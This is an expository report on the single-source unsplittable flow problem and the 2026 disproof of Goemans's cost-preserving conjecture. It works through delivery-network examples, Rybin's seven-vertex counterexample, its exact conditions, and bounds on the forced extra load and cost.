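# What the disproof of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture changes for unsplittable flow and approximation algorithms

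## The flow problem, the 1999 theorem and the conjecture about cost

Single-source unsplittable flow is a problem in combinatorial optimization, which studies how to pick the best option from a finite but usually enormous set. A network connects one source to several destinations. Each destination demands a fixed amount of a good, all of which must travel along a single path. *Single-source unsplittable flow* (Kleinberg, 1996) introduced the problem as a generalization of the older question of whether a network contains paths from one source to several destinations that never share a link. Much of the later research concerns a theorem and a conjecture. The theorem, published by Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans in 1999, limits how much extra traffic the single-path rule can force onto any link. Goemans then conjectured that one can always stay within the same limit without increasing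 the cost. A small counterexample disproved the conjecture in July 2026.

### A delivery network

*Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) motivates the problem with freight, where a planner may divide an order among several routes on paper but must send the actual shipment in one piece. In an example worked out for this report, a depot serves three customers who want 6, 4 and 4 tonnes. One main road runs from the depot to a northern warehouse and another to a southern warehouse, and a local road runs from each warehouse to each customer. Each main road has room for 7 tonnes. The northern one costs 1 per tonne and the southern one 2. The local roads are free and have room for everything.

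Formally, the roads are the arcs of a directed graph, so each has a fixed direction. The depot is the source $s$, the customers are the terminals and their orders are the demands. The load on an arc is the total amount it carries, and its capacity is the most it is supposed to carry. Every arc has a nonnegative cost per unit of flow, and the cost of a plan is the sum of load times unit cost over all arcs. The largest single demand, here 6 tonnes, is written $d_{\max}$.

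A fractional flow may divide each terminal's demand among several paths. If the planner sends half of every order north and half south, each main road carries 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 tonnes, exactly its capacity, and the plan costs 7 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 21. No fractional flow within the capacities is cheaper, because the orders total 14 tonnes and must fill both main roads.

An unsplittable flow sends each terminal's whole demand along one path. With two routes for each of three customers, there are eight such plans, which fall into six patterns. Every plan overloads a main road because the orders are all even numbers, so no selection of them adds up to 7.

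| Orders sent south | Load on northern road | Load on southern road | Cost | Largest excess over the fractional load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| one of the 4s | 10 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| the 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| both 4s | 6 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| the 6 and one 4 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 3 |
| all | 0 | 14 | 28 | 7 |

The last column also covers the local roads. A local road to the 6-tonne customer carries 3 tonnes in the fractional flow and 6 when the whole order uses it, so the figure never drops below 3. A plan's additive violation is this excess divided by $d_{\max}$. It is one half in the four middle rows and seven sixths in the first and last.

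### Easy when flow can split, hard when it cannot

Finding the best fractional flow is a linear program, a problem in which the constraints and the quantity to minimize are linear in the unknowns. It needs only one unknown for each arc $a$, the load $x(a)$. Outflow must exceed inflow by the total demand at the source, inflow must exceed outflow by the demand $d_t$ at each terminal $t$, and the two must be equal at every other vertex. Each load must be nonnegative and within the arc's capacity. The planner need not track whose goods are on which arc, because the planner can split any solution into paths from the source to the terminals afterwards. Algorithms solve such linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

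A fractional flow within the capacities exists if and only if, for every set of vertices that excludes the source, the total capacity of the arcs entering the set is at least the total demand of the terminals inside it (Dinitz, Garg and Goemans, 1999, *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem*).

No comparable test works for unsplittable flows. Dinitz and colleagues point to the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a demand, two parallel arcs join the source to a common destination, and each arc has a capacity of half the total. An unsplittable flow within the capacities exists exactly when the numbers split evenly. Partition is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm decides every such case unless P = NP. Skutella (2002) showed in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem*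 that, with costs and a budget, the problem also includes Knapsack, the task of packing the most valuable selection of items into limited space. Kolliopoulos (2005) notes in *Minimum-cost single-source 2-splittable flow* that the problem is strongly NP-complete even without a budget, so it stays hard when all the numbers in the input are small.

The difficulty comes from unequal demands. If every terminal wants the same amount $d$, we can take any fractional flow, round the load on each arc up to the next multiple of $d$, and treat the result as the arc's capacity. By a classical theorem on network flows, which Skutella uses repeatedly, there is then a cheapest flow whose loads are all multiples of $d$, and it splits into paths that carry $d$ each. No load rises by as much as $d$ and the cost does not increase, so the conjecture is true for equal demands. The argument fails for orders of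 6 and 4 tonnes because their common unit is 2 tonnes, and a flow in 2-tonne pieces may send the pieces of one order along different roads.

### Rounding and what a guarantee measures

The usual approach to a hard problem like this is to drop the constraint that makes it hard, solve the easier problem, and then adjust the solution to satisfy that constraint. Here the constraint is that each demand must follow a single path. The problem without it is the linear relaxation, and rounding turns its fractional solution into an unsplittable flow.

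The minimum cost of a fractional flow within given capacities is also a lower bound on the cost of any unsplittable flow within them, because every unsplittable flow is a fractional flow. An algorithm can compute this bound even though the minimum unsplittable cost may be too hard to compute. If rounding always keeps the cost within some factor of the bound, it also keeps the cost within that factor of the unsplittable minimum, which is an approximation guarantee.

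A limit on the additive violation also gives an approximation algorithm for congestion. The congestion factor of a flow is the largest ratio of load to capacity over all arcs. Let $\alpha \ge 1$ be the smallest number such that some fractional flow fits when every capacity $u(a)$ is multiplied by $\alpha$; no unsplittable flow can fit with a smaller factor. Suppose that rounding this fractional flow adds at most $d_{\max}$ to the load on each arc, and that every capacity is at least $d_{\max}$ (the no-bottleneck assumption). The load on an arc is then at most $\alpha u(a) + d_{\max} \le \alpha u(a) + u(a) \le 2\alpha u(a)$, so the congestion is within a factor of 2 of the best possible.

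### The two statements

Let $x(a)$ be the load of the given fractional flow on arc $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the cost per unit of flow on $a$. The load $y(a)$ of an unsplittable flow is the sum of the demands $d_t$ over all terminals $t$ whose path uses $a$.

| | Dinitz–Garg–Goemans theorem | Goemans' conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Given | any fractional flow $x$ | any fractional flow $x$ and any costs $c \ge 0$ |
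| Some unsplittable flow $y$ has | $y(a) \le x(a) + d_{\max}$ on every arc $a$ | $y(a) \le x(a) + d_{\max}$ on every arc $a$, and $\sum_a c(a)\,y(a) \le \sum_a c(a)\,x(a)$ |
| Status | proved in 1999 | disproved in 2026 |

Neither column includes capacities. In *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs*, Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023) describe this as the worst-case assumption that each arc has just enough capacity for its fractional load. The assumption loses no generality, because if $x$ respects some larger capacities $u$, then $y(a) \le u(a) + d_{\max}$ follows immediately.

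Dinitz and colleagues proved slightly more than the table shows. In their theorem the excess is strictly less than $d_{\max}$, and they gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the unsplittable flow. They also constructed networks in which every unsplittable flow has an excess on some arc as close to $d_{\max}$ as one likes, so the bound cannot be lowered to a smaller multiple of $d_{\max}$. Some later papers, including *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (Swamy, Traub and colleagues, 2025), include a polynomial-time algorithm in the conjecture, while others state only that the flow exists. The counterexample disproves both versions, because the required flow does not exist in it.

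In the delivery network, the plans in the four middle rows of the first table meet the theorem's bound on load. Two of them, costing 18 and 20, also meet the conjecture's bound on cost. The cheapest plan, which sends everything on the northern road, costs only 14 but exceeds the fractional load there by 7 tonnes, more than $d_{\max}$. The conjecture was that some plan always meets both bounds, but the theorem does not limit cost. Skutella built an example in which the fractional flow costs $2\varepsilon$, for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, while any unsplittable flow that the 1999 algorithm produces costs at least 1. The example applies only to that algorithm, so it left open whether another could be cost-preserving, meaning that its unsplittable flow never costs more than the fractional flow it starts from.

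Work on the conjecture can leave out networks with directed cycles. If a fractional flow sends goods around a cycle, subtracting the smallest load on the cycle from each of its arcs still leaves every terminal with its demand. No load grows, and the cost does not rise because no arc has a negative cost. Each subtraction empties at least one arc, so the process ends, and deleting the empty arcs leaves an acyclic network with a fractional flow $x' \le x$. An unsplittable flow that meets both of the conjecture's conditions for $x'$ also meets them for $x$. This reduction works because the conjecture bounds loads from above. It does not preserve a guarantee that loads will not *fall* too far, so conjectures that include one have to assume an acyclic network from the start.

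The conjecture also has an equivalent form without costs, which Martens, Salazar and Skutella (2007) made the basis of their work in *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows*. In this form, the conjecture is that every fractional flow is a weighted average of unsplittable flows, each of which exceeds it by at most $d_{\max}$ on any arc. The delivery network shows why the two forms are equivalent. One plan sends the 6 south and both 4s north, and another does the opposite. Their average is the half-and-half fractional flow, on the local roads as well as the main ones, and their costs, 20 and 22, average to its cost of 21. With any other tolls, the two costs would still average to the fractional cost, so at least one of the plans would cost no more than that.

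The converse also holds. If a fractional flow is not an average of this kind, a standard result in convex geometry gives arc weights under which every unsplittable flow within the load bound costs more than the fractional one. Some of these weights may be negative, but costs may not be. In an acyclic network, one can fix this by assigning each vertex $v$ a number $\pi(v)$ and adding $\pi(u) - \pi(v)$ to the weight of each arc from $u$ to $v$. This changes the cost of every flow that satisfies the demands by the same amount, and if the numbers decrease steeply enough along the arcs, all the weights become nonnegative. A counterexample to the conjecture is therefore a fractional flow that is not an average of unsplittable flows within the load bound.

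### Whose conjecture it was

Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved the theorem, but the conjecture is due to Goemans alone. The 1999 paper does not deal with costs. The conjecture seems to have first appeared in print in the closing remarks of a paper by Skutella, who credits it to a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000 and thanks him for prompting the research by pointing it out.

Press reports gave the conjecture the theorem's name. Nikitas (2026), in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, an article for HuffPost Greece, called it the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture. Ge and colleagues reprint the first prompt from the AI session that produced the counterexample, and it uses the same name. A reader who knows the 1999 result by its authors' names could easily conclude that the theorem has been disproved.

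### Why it mattered, and what happened to it

Researchers wanted the conjecture to be true because a single rounding step would then have controlled both load and cost. Under the no-bottleneck assumption, an efficient version would have kept congestion within a factor of 2 of the optimum without exceeding the budget. Kolliopoulos described achieving both as an important open question that had attracted a lot of attention. Skutella's result, the best at the time, stayed within the budget but only guaranteed congestion within a factor of 3 of the optimum.

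Goemans' conjecture is false. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports that Dmitry Rybin announced a seven-vertex counterexample on 22 July 2026, from a session with the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The 1999 theorem still holds, and *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (Bérczi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as proved alongside the disproof of the conjecture. The effect on the rounding algorithms and the related conjectures depends on how the seven-vertex network violates the conjecture and by how much.

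## The seven-vertex counterexample and why it works

### The network

In Rybin's network, a chain of free arcs runs from the source $s$ through three junctions, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The chain connects to three terminals. Terminals $t_1$ and $t_3$ each demand 15 units and $t_2$ demands 10, so $d_{\max} = 15$.

Each terminal has two incoming arcs and no outgoing ones, and each junction can be reached from the source in only one way, so every terminal has exactly two paths from the source. The cheap path follows the chain and has zero cost. The costly path skips part or all of the chain and ends with an arc of positive cost. Ge and colleagues give the paths and the fractional flow as follows.

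| Terminal | Demand | Cheap path | Flow on it | Costly path | Flow on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 15 | $s \to u \to v \to t_1$ | 5 | $s \to t_1$ | 10 |
| $t_2$ | 10 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to t_2$ | 4 | $s \to t_2$ | 6 |
| $t_3$ | 15 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to t_3$ | 5 | $s \to u \to t_3$ | 10 |

The load on each of the nine arcs is the sum of the flows on the paths that use it. The arc $s \to u$, for example, carries 5 units for $t_1$, 4 for $t_2$ and all 15 for $t_3$, because both of $t_3$'s paths begin with it. The limit in the table below is the fractional load plus 15, which is the maximum load on the arc for an unsplittable flow under Goemans' conjecture.

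| Arc | Cost per unit | Fractional load | Limit | Paths that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s \to u$ | 0 | 24 | 39 | cheap paths of $t_1$ and $t_2$, both paths of $t_3$ |
| $u \to v$ | 0 | 14 | 29 | all three cheap paths |
| $v \to w$ | 0 | 9 | 24 | cheap paths of $t_2$ and $t_3$ |
| $v \to t_1$ | 0 | 5 | 20 | cheap path of $t_1$ |
| $w \to t_2$ | 0 | 4 | 19 | cheap path of $t_2$ |
| $w \to t_3$ | 0 | 5 | 20 | cheap path of $t_3$ |
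| $s \to t_1$ | 2 | 10 | 25 | costly path of $t_1$ |
| $s \to t_2$ | 3 | 6 | 21 | costly path of $t_2$ |
| $u \to t_3$ | 2 | 10 | 25 | costly path of $t_3$ |

Only the last three arcs have nonzero cost, so the fractional flow costs $2 \times 10 + 3 \times 6 + 2 \times 10 = 58$.

### Checking all eight unsplittable flows

Each of the three terminals has two paths, so there are eight unsplittable flows. The six arcs that enter terminals can never exceed their limits, because each carries at most one terminal's demand and no demand is larger than $d_{\max}$. Only the three arcs of the chain can exceed their limits.

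Sending a terminal's whole demand along its costly path costs $15 \times 2$, $10 \times 3$ or $15 \times 2$, which is 30 in every case. The cost of an unsplittable flow is therefore 30 times the number of terminals whose demand takes the costly path.

| Terminals on cheap paths | Load on $s \to u$ (limit 39) | Load on $u \to v$ (limit 29) | Load on $v \to w$ (limit 24) | Cost | Within the limits? |
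|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
| $t_1$ | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| $t_2$ | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| $t_3$ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | **40** | 25 | 10 | 30 | no |
| $t_1$ and $t_3$ | 30 | **30** | 15 | 30 | no |
| $t_2$ and $t_3$ | 25 | 25 | **25** | 30 | no |
| all three | **40** | **40** | **25** | 0 | no |

Four unsplittable flows stay within the limits, consistent with the 1999 theorem. Each puts at least two terminals on costly paths and so costs at least 60, but the conjecture required one that costs at most 58.

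Each pair of low-cost paths exceeds its limit by one unit. An allowance of 16 units instead of 15 would admit all three pairs and reduce the cost to 30. Other numbers and graphs force larger violations.

### Three conflicts in a triangle

Two terminals conflict if they cannot both use their cheap paths within the limits. In Rybin's network, every pair of the three terminals conflicts, so drawing the terminals as points and joining each conflicting pair with a line gives a triangle. Afrasyab explains the counterexample through stable sets, which are sets of points with no line between any two. The terminals on cheap paths must form a stable set, and a stable set in a triangle has at most one point, so at most one terminal can use its cheap path within the limits.

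The fractional flow sends $5/15 = 1/3$ of $t_1$'s demand, $4/10 = 2/5$ of $t_2$'s and $5/15 = 1/3$ of $t_3$'s along cheap paths. These shares add up to $16/15$. Every unsplittable flow within the limits uses at most one cheap path, so in any weighted average of such flows the shares add up to at most 1. The fractional flow is therefore not such an average, and the conjecture fails in its form without costs.

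Because of this small excess, every unsplittable flow within the limits costs more than the fractional flow. The fractional shares on the costly paths add up to $3 - 16/15 = 29/15$, so the fractional flow costs $29/15 \times 30 = 58$. An unsplittable flow within the limits needs at least two costly paths, so it costs at least 60.

Two terminals would not have been enough. Suppose that only terminals $i$ and $j$ have a choice of path, with $d_i \ge d_j$, and that they conflict on some arc. Both cheap paths must use that arc and both costly paths must avoid it. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the shares of the two demands that the fractional flow sends along cheap paths. The conflict means that

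$$d_i + d_j > p_i d_i + p_j d_j + d_{\max}.$$

Since $d_i \le d_{\max}$, we have $p_i d_i + p_j d_j < d_j$. Replacing $d_i$ by the smaller $d_j$ on the left gives $(p_i + p_j)\,d_j < d_j$, so $p_i + p_j < 1$. The shares are small because an arc can produce a conflict only if its fractional load is small. The fractional flow is then a weighted average of three unsplittable flows within the limits. One puts only $i$ on its cheap path, with weight $p_i$, another puts only $j$ on its cheap path, with weight $p_j$, and the third puts both on costly paths, with the remaining weight.

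The same inequality holds for each pair in Rybin's network, where the pairwise sums of the shares are $11/15$, $2/3$ and $11/15$. But together the three inequalities only keep the total of all three shares below $3/2$. Rybin's total is $16/15$, which is too large for an average of stable sets in a triangle, where the total cannot exceed 1.

This gap cannot arise if the points split into two groups with lines only between the groups. In that case, a classical theorem guarantees that any shares satisfying the inequality for every conflicting pair are an average of stable sets. Such a split is impossible exactly when the lines contain a cycle of odd length, and the shortest such cycle is a triangle.

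### Why each conflict needs its own arc

The three conflicts cannot all occur on one arc that the three cheap paths share, such as $u \to v$. For $t_1$ and $t_2$ to conflict there, their combined 25 units would have to exceed the fractional load plus 15, so the fractional load would have to be below 10. Every demand is at least 10, so the three shares would then add up to less than 1.

Rybin's network avoids this because a different set of path choices affects each arc of the chain. On $s \to u$, only the paths chosen for $t_1$ and $t_2$ matter, since $t_3$'s 15 units cross that arc whichever path they take. All three choices matter on $u \to v$. On $v \to w$, only those for $t_2$ and $t_3$ matter, since neither of $t_1$'s paths reaches that arc. So $t_3$'s flow along its cheap path does not loosen the limit on $t_1$ and $t_2$, and $t_1$'s flow does not loosen the limit on $t_2$ and $t_3$.

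This arrangement requires $t_3$'s costly arc to start at $u$. If it started at $s$, the fractional load on $s \to u$ would drop from 24 to 14 and the limit from 39 to 29. Terminals $t_1$ and $t_2$ could then both use their cheap paths, because $t_3$ would no longer add 15 units to $s \to u$ and their 25 units would fit. The total cost would be 30, well below 58.

Ge and colleagues examined every alternative of this type. They first deleted the three costly arcs, which leaves a tree with a single path to each terminal. No counterexample can exist on a tree, because the fractional flow is already unsplittable. They then added at most one shortcut into each terminal. Each shortcut leaves the terminal's original path early enough to skip at least one arc of the chain. With one or two shortcuts, the conjecture holds for all demands, fractional flows and costs, by the argument for two terminals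 above.

Three shortcuts can be placed in 18 ways, or 12 if we treat $t_2$ and $t_3$ as interchangeable. Only Rybin's placement can produce a counterexample. In six of the other 11, some pair of terminals has no arc that both of their choices affect, so the three pairs cannot all conflict. In the remaining five, $t_1$ could conflict with the other two terminals only on an arc that all three choices affect. If all three pairs conflict, the shares total less than 1 by the single-arc argument. If some pair does not conflict, the fractional flow is again an average of unsplittable flows within the limits.

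This uniqueness is relative to the tree they started from, and other trees lead to other counterexamples.

### The exact conditions on this graph

On Rybin's graph, the numbers can vary a good deal. Let $d_1, d_2, d_3$ be the demands and let $z_1, z_2, z_3$ be the amounts that the fractional flow sends along the cheap paths. Ge and colleagues proved that costs which make a counterexample exist if and only if four inequalities hold:

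$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1 + d_2 &> z_1 + z_2 + d_{\max},\\
d_1 + d_3 &> z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + d_{\max},\\
d_2 + d_3 &> z_2 + z_3 + d_{\max},\\
\frac{z_1}{d_1} + \frac{z_2}{d_2} + \frac{z_3}{d_3} &> 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three inequalities are the conflicts on $s \to u$, $u \to v$ and $v \to w$. In the first, $t_3$'s demand cancels because it appears in both the fractional and the unsplittable load. The fourth inequality makes the shares too large to come from averaging flows that each use at most one cheap path. With Rybin's numbers, the four inequalities are $25 > 24$, $30 > 29$, $25 > 24$ and $16/15 > 1$.

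The inequalities are sufficient because one can always choose the costs as in Rybin's example, so that sending any terminal's whole demand along its costly path costs the same amount $K$. The fractional flow then costs $K(3 - \text{total share})$, which is less than $2K$, while every unsplittable flow within the limits costs at least $2K$.

A counterexample needs all three conflicts, because otherwise the fractional flow is an average of unsplittable flows within the limits. If only one or two pairs conflict, this follows because the lines contain no odd cycle. If no pair conflicts, only the selection with all three terminals on cheap paths can break a limit. If it does, the overload on $u \to v$ forces the shares to add up to less than 2, which makes the fractional flow an average of the other seven selections. If all three pairs conflict, the fourth inequality holds exactly when the fractional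 flow is not an average of unsplittable flows within the limits.

The conditions don't involve costs because Ge and colleagues showed that, on this graph, the cheap paths can be assumed to be free without loss of generality. Moving a terminal from its cheap path to its costly path never breaks a limit. A terminal whose chain path is more expensive than its other path can therefore always switch, so its costs do not help create a counterexample. If any nonnegative costs produce a counterexample, then costs on the three costly arcs alone also produce one.

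Those three costs still have to be in balance. Let $K_1, K_2, K_3$ be the costs of sending each whole demand along its costly path. An unsplittable flow within the limits can save at most the largest of the three by using one cheap path, while the fractional flow saves a share of each. With Rybin's flow, the costs produce a counterexample exactly when

$$\tfrac{1}{3}K_1 + \tfrac{2}{5}K_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}K_3 > \max(K_1, K_2, K_3).$$

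When each $K_i$ is 30, the left side is 32, and the difference of 2 is the gap between 58 and 60. If $K_1$ and $K_3$ stay at 30, $K_2$ can be anything between 25 and $33\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the cost per unit on $s \to t_2$ can be anything between 2.5 and $3\tfrac{1}{3}$. Rybin's 3 is the only integer in that range.

### Which demands can produce a counterexample

Some demands satisfy the four inequalities for a suitable fractional flow and others never do. Write $S \le M \le d_{\max}$ for the three demands in order of size. Ge and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists on this graph exactly when the smallest demand belongs to the middle terminal, $t_2$, and

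$$\frac12 < \rho < 1, \qquad \frac{M}{d_{\max}} > \frac{\rho^2}{3\rho - \rho^2 - 1}, \qquad \text{where } \rho = \frac{S}{d_{\max}}.$$

The smallest demand must therefore be less than the largest but more than half of it, and the second-largest must not be much smaller than the largest.

The position of the smallest demand matters because $t_2$ is the only terminal whose routing affects all three arcs of the chain. If $t_3$ had the smallest demand instead and $t_1$ the largest, the second inequality would become $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 < d_3$. Every demand is at least $d_3$, so the shares would sum to less than 1. If $t_2$ had the largest demand, combining the second and third inequalities would give the same result. The remaining cases follow by the symmetry between $t_1$ and $t_3$.

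The lower limit of one half is easiest to see when $t_1$ and $t_3$ both demand $d_{\max}$. The first and third inequalities then become $z_1 + z_2 < d_2$ and $z_2 + z_3 < d_2$. If $d_2 \le d_{\max}/2$, then $1/d_{\max} \le 1/d_2 - 1/d_{\max}$, and so

$$\frac{z_1}{d_{\max}} + \frac{z_2}{d_2} + \frac{z_3}{d_{\max}} \;\le\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{d_{\max}} + (z_2 + z_3)\left(\frac{1}{d_2} - \frac{1}{d_{\max}}\right) \;<\; \frac{d_2}{d_{\max}} + 1 - \frac{d_2}{d_{\max}} = 1.$$

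The fourth inequality therefore fails. At the other extreme, if all three demands equal $d_{\max}$, the second inequality gives $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 < d_{\max}$ and the shares again add up to less than 1. This agrees with the general proof of the conjecture for equal demands.

The condition on the second-largest demand is strictest near the ends of the range for $\rho$, where the right-hand side approaches 1. It is loosest at $\rho = 2/3$, where the right-hand side is $4/5$, so on this graph the second-largest demand must exceed four fifths of the largest. Rybin's demands of 15, 10 and 15 have $\rho = 2/3$. With a largest demand of 15 and a smallest of 10, the second-largest could be anything above 12.

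The path flows also come from a small change to a simpler choice, in which each cheap path carries 5 units. With that choice, the first three inequalities hold with equality ($25 = 25$, $30 = 30$ and $25 = 25$), so each pair of cheap paths just fits. Taking one unit off $t_2$'s cheap path lowers all three right-hand sides by one, because $z_2$ appears in each. Every pair then conflicts, and the total share falls only from $7/6$ to $16/15$.

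When Ge and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Pro their theorems and asked for more integer examples, it found this pattern in general form:

$$z_1 = d_1 - d_2, \qquad z_2 = 2d_2 - d_{\max} - 1, \qquad z_3 = d_3 - d_2.$$

If these amounts are positive and the total share exceeds 1, the demands give a counterexample. The model produced six, none of them a rescaling of Rybin's. One has demands 10, 7 and 10 and costs per unit of 5, 7 and 5. Its fractional flow sends 3 units along each cheap path and costs 98, while its cheapest unsplittable flow within the limits costs 99. Another, with demands 15, 12 and 16, shows that the two end terminals need not have equal demands.

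Counterexamples are still rare on this graph. Ge and colleagues calculated that choosing the demands, path flows and three costs uniformly at random, after rescaling, produces one about once in 1.2 million tries. A sensible search is easier than this figure suggests because it doesn't have to guess the costs. For given demands and flows, a computer can test whether the fractional flow is an average of the unsplittable flows that stay within the limits. If it isn't, the test also finds costs that complete the counterexample. It was harder to find a graph that has any counterexamples.

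### How Rybin found it and others checked it

Rybin sent GPT-5.6 Pro four prompts, and the model reasoned for about 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes, more than five hours in all. Ge and colleagues studied the public transcript, which shows that the model first tried to build a counterexample from small modules that each enforced a conflict, but connecting the modules opened extra paths that removed the conflicts. The model also reported testing 7,248 small layered instances and 378 larger random networks without finding a counterexample. The seven-vertex graph appeared in the fourth response, and the transcript does not show how the model arrived at it. The model then gave the two end terminals equal demands and equal shares, and stated three inequalities that are the exact conditions for this symmetric case.

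Ramos and colleagues wrote their Isabelle proof with AI assistance. Its entry in an online archive of formal proofs is dated 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's announcement, and the proof document is dated 7 August. Isabelle checked that each terminal has exactly two paths, that the fractional flow is valid and costs 58, and that every unsplittable flow within the limits costs at least 60. The source file, *Theory Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, also covers the version of the conjecture in which the excess must stay strictly below $d_{\max}$, which is stronger and therefore also false. In a note dated 27 July, Afrasyab reported a separate check by a program that derived all six paths from the list of arcs and tested the eight unsplittable flows in exact arithmetic.

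## How much extra load or cost the counterexamples force

If the allowance is raised from 15 units to 16, every pair of cheap paths fits and Rybin's instance is no longer a counterexample. The instance therefore rules out cost preservation only for additive violations below 16/15 of the maximum demand.

Even this small excess makes the problem with costs different from the one without, where Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that a violation of $d_{\max}$ is always enough. The published counterexamples address only a violation of exactly $d_{\max}$, so the bounds below on larger violations and on cost are this report's own calculations, based mostly on conditions that Ge and colleagues proved.

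### The largest violation on Rybin's graph

Let $\lambda$ be the additive violation that the rounding may use. The three conflict conditions for Rybin's graph become

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1 + d_2 &> z_1 + z_2 + \lambda d_{\max},\\
d_1 + d_3 &> z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + \lambda d_{\max},\\
d_2 + d_3 &> z_2 + z_3 + \lambda d_{\max},
\end{aligned}
$$

and the fourth condition, that the cheap-path shares add up to more than 1, stays the same. For every $\lambda \ge 1$, these four inequalities are still necessary and sufficient for a counterexample. An unsplittable flow with one cheap path still fits, because it adds at most $d_{\max}$ to any arc. The argument that all three pairs must conflict also still works, because it only needs the allowance to be at least $d_{\max}$.

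To find the largest possible $\lambda$, measure everything in units of $d_{\max}$. Let the two end terminals demand 1 each and the middle terminal $t_2$ demand $\beta$. Suppose first that the shares add up to exactly 1, with $r$ for each end terminal and $1 - 2r$ for $t_2$. The cheap paths then carry $r$, $\beta(1-2r)$ and $r$. Substituting these amounts shows that $t_2$ conflicts with each end terminal as long as

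$$\lambda < 1 + r(2\beta - 1),$$

and that the end terminals conflict with each other as long as

$$\lambda < 2 - \beta - 2r(1 - \beta).$$

For $\beta$ between $1/2$ and 1, the first limit rises with $r$ and the second falls. The best choice makes them equal, which happens at $r = 1 - \beta$, and both limits are then

$$1 + (1 - \beta)(2\beta - 1).$$

This is largest at $\beta = 3/4$, where it equals $9/8$. The shares must sum to slightly more than 1, so we send a little more of $t_2$'s demand along its cheap path, which slightly lowers the limit. Rybin's graph therefore has a counterexample for every $\lambda$ below $9/8$, but this construction gives none at $9/8$.

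Unequal end demands do not improve the bound. For $\lambda = 1$, Ge and colleagues bounded the total share by adding suitable multiples of the three conflict inequalities. The same multiples work for larger $\lambda$. If the smallest demand is $\rho$ and the second-largest is $\sigma$, again in units of $d_{\max}$, they give

$$\text{total share} < 4 - \rho - \frac{\rho}{\sigma} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}.$$

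The right-hand side is largest when $\sigma = 1$. It then exceeds 1 only if $\lambda < 3\rho - 2\rho^2$, and $3\rho - 2\rho^2$ is at most 9/8. This covers the case where $t_2$ has the smallest demand and that demand exceeds half of $d_{\max}$. Other demands produce no counterexample even at $\lambda = 1$, so 9/8 is the exact limit for this graph.

One instance has demands 40, 30 and 40, cheap-path flows 10, 16 and 10, and costs per unit of 3, 4 and 3 on the costly arcs. The fractional flow costs $3 \times 30 + 4 \times 14 + 3 \times 30 = 236$. Routing two demands on their cheap paths requires an allowance of 44 for each of the three pairs ($70 - 26$, $80 - 36$ and $70 - 26$). With a smaller allowance, an unsplittable flow must therefore send at least two demands along their costly paths. Each of these costs 120, so the total is at least 240, which exceeds the fractional cost. Since the largest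 demand is 40, this rules out every violation below $44/40 = 11/10$ of the largest demand.

The instance above is the case $n = 5$ of a family with demands $8n$, $6n$ and $8n$, cheap-path flows $2n$, $3n + 1$ and $2n$, and the same costs per unit. The fractional flow costs $48n - 4$, while every unsplittable flow with a violation below $9/8 - 1/(8n)$ costs at least $48n$. As $n$ grows, this threshold approaches $9/8$ but the cost gap stays at 4, so the forced increase becomes a tiny fraction of the total cost.

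No published lower bound for the cost-preserving problem appears to exceed 9/8. Bérczi and colleagues built a family of instances that force violations approaching 11/10, but for a special case of the Morell–Skutella conjecture, which ignores costs and also limits how far a load may fall. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues described the question of whether any constant multiple of $d_{\max}$ is enough in general as wide open, and a lower bound of 9/8 does not settle it. For planar acyclic networks, including Rybin's, $2d_{\max}$ is known to be enough.

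### The extra cost of staying within the limit

A planner who cannot exceed the fractional loads by more than $d_{\max}$ can accept a higher cost instead. In Rybin's instance, the cost rises from 58 to at least 60, an increase of at least 3.4%.

How large can the increase be on this graph? Suppose that sending any terminal's whole demand along its costly path costs the same amount $K$, and let $T$ be the total share on cheap paths. The fractional flow costs $K(3 - T)$ and the cheapest unsplittable flow within the limits costs $2K$, so the ratio is $2/(3 - T)$. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bound on the total share is $4 - 2\rho - 1/\rho$, which is largest at $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. There $T$ can approach $4 - 2\sqrt{2} \approx 1.172$, and the ratio approaches

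$$\frac{2}{2\sqrt{2} - 1} \approx 1.094.$$

On Rybin's graph, keeping the extra load within $d_{\max}$ can cost up to about 9.4% more than the fractional flow. For example, with demands of 100, 70 and 100, cheap-path flows of 30, 39 and 30, and costs per unit of 7, 10 and 7, the fractional flow costs 1,290. The cheapest unsplittable flow within the limits costs 1,400, about 8.5% more.

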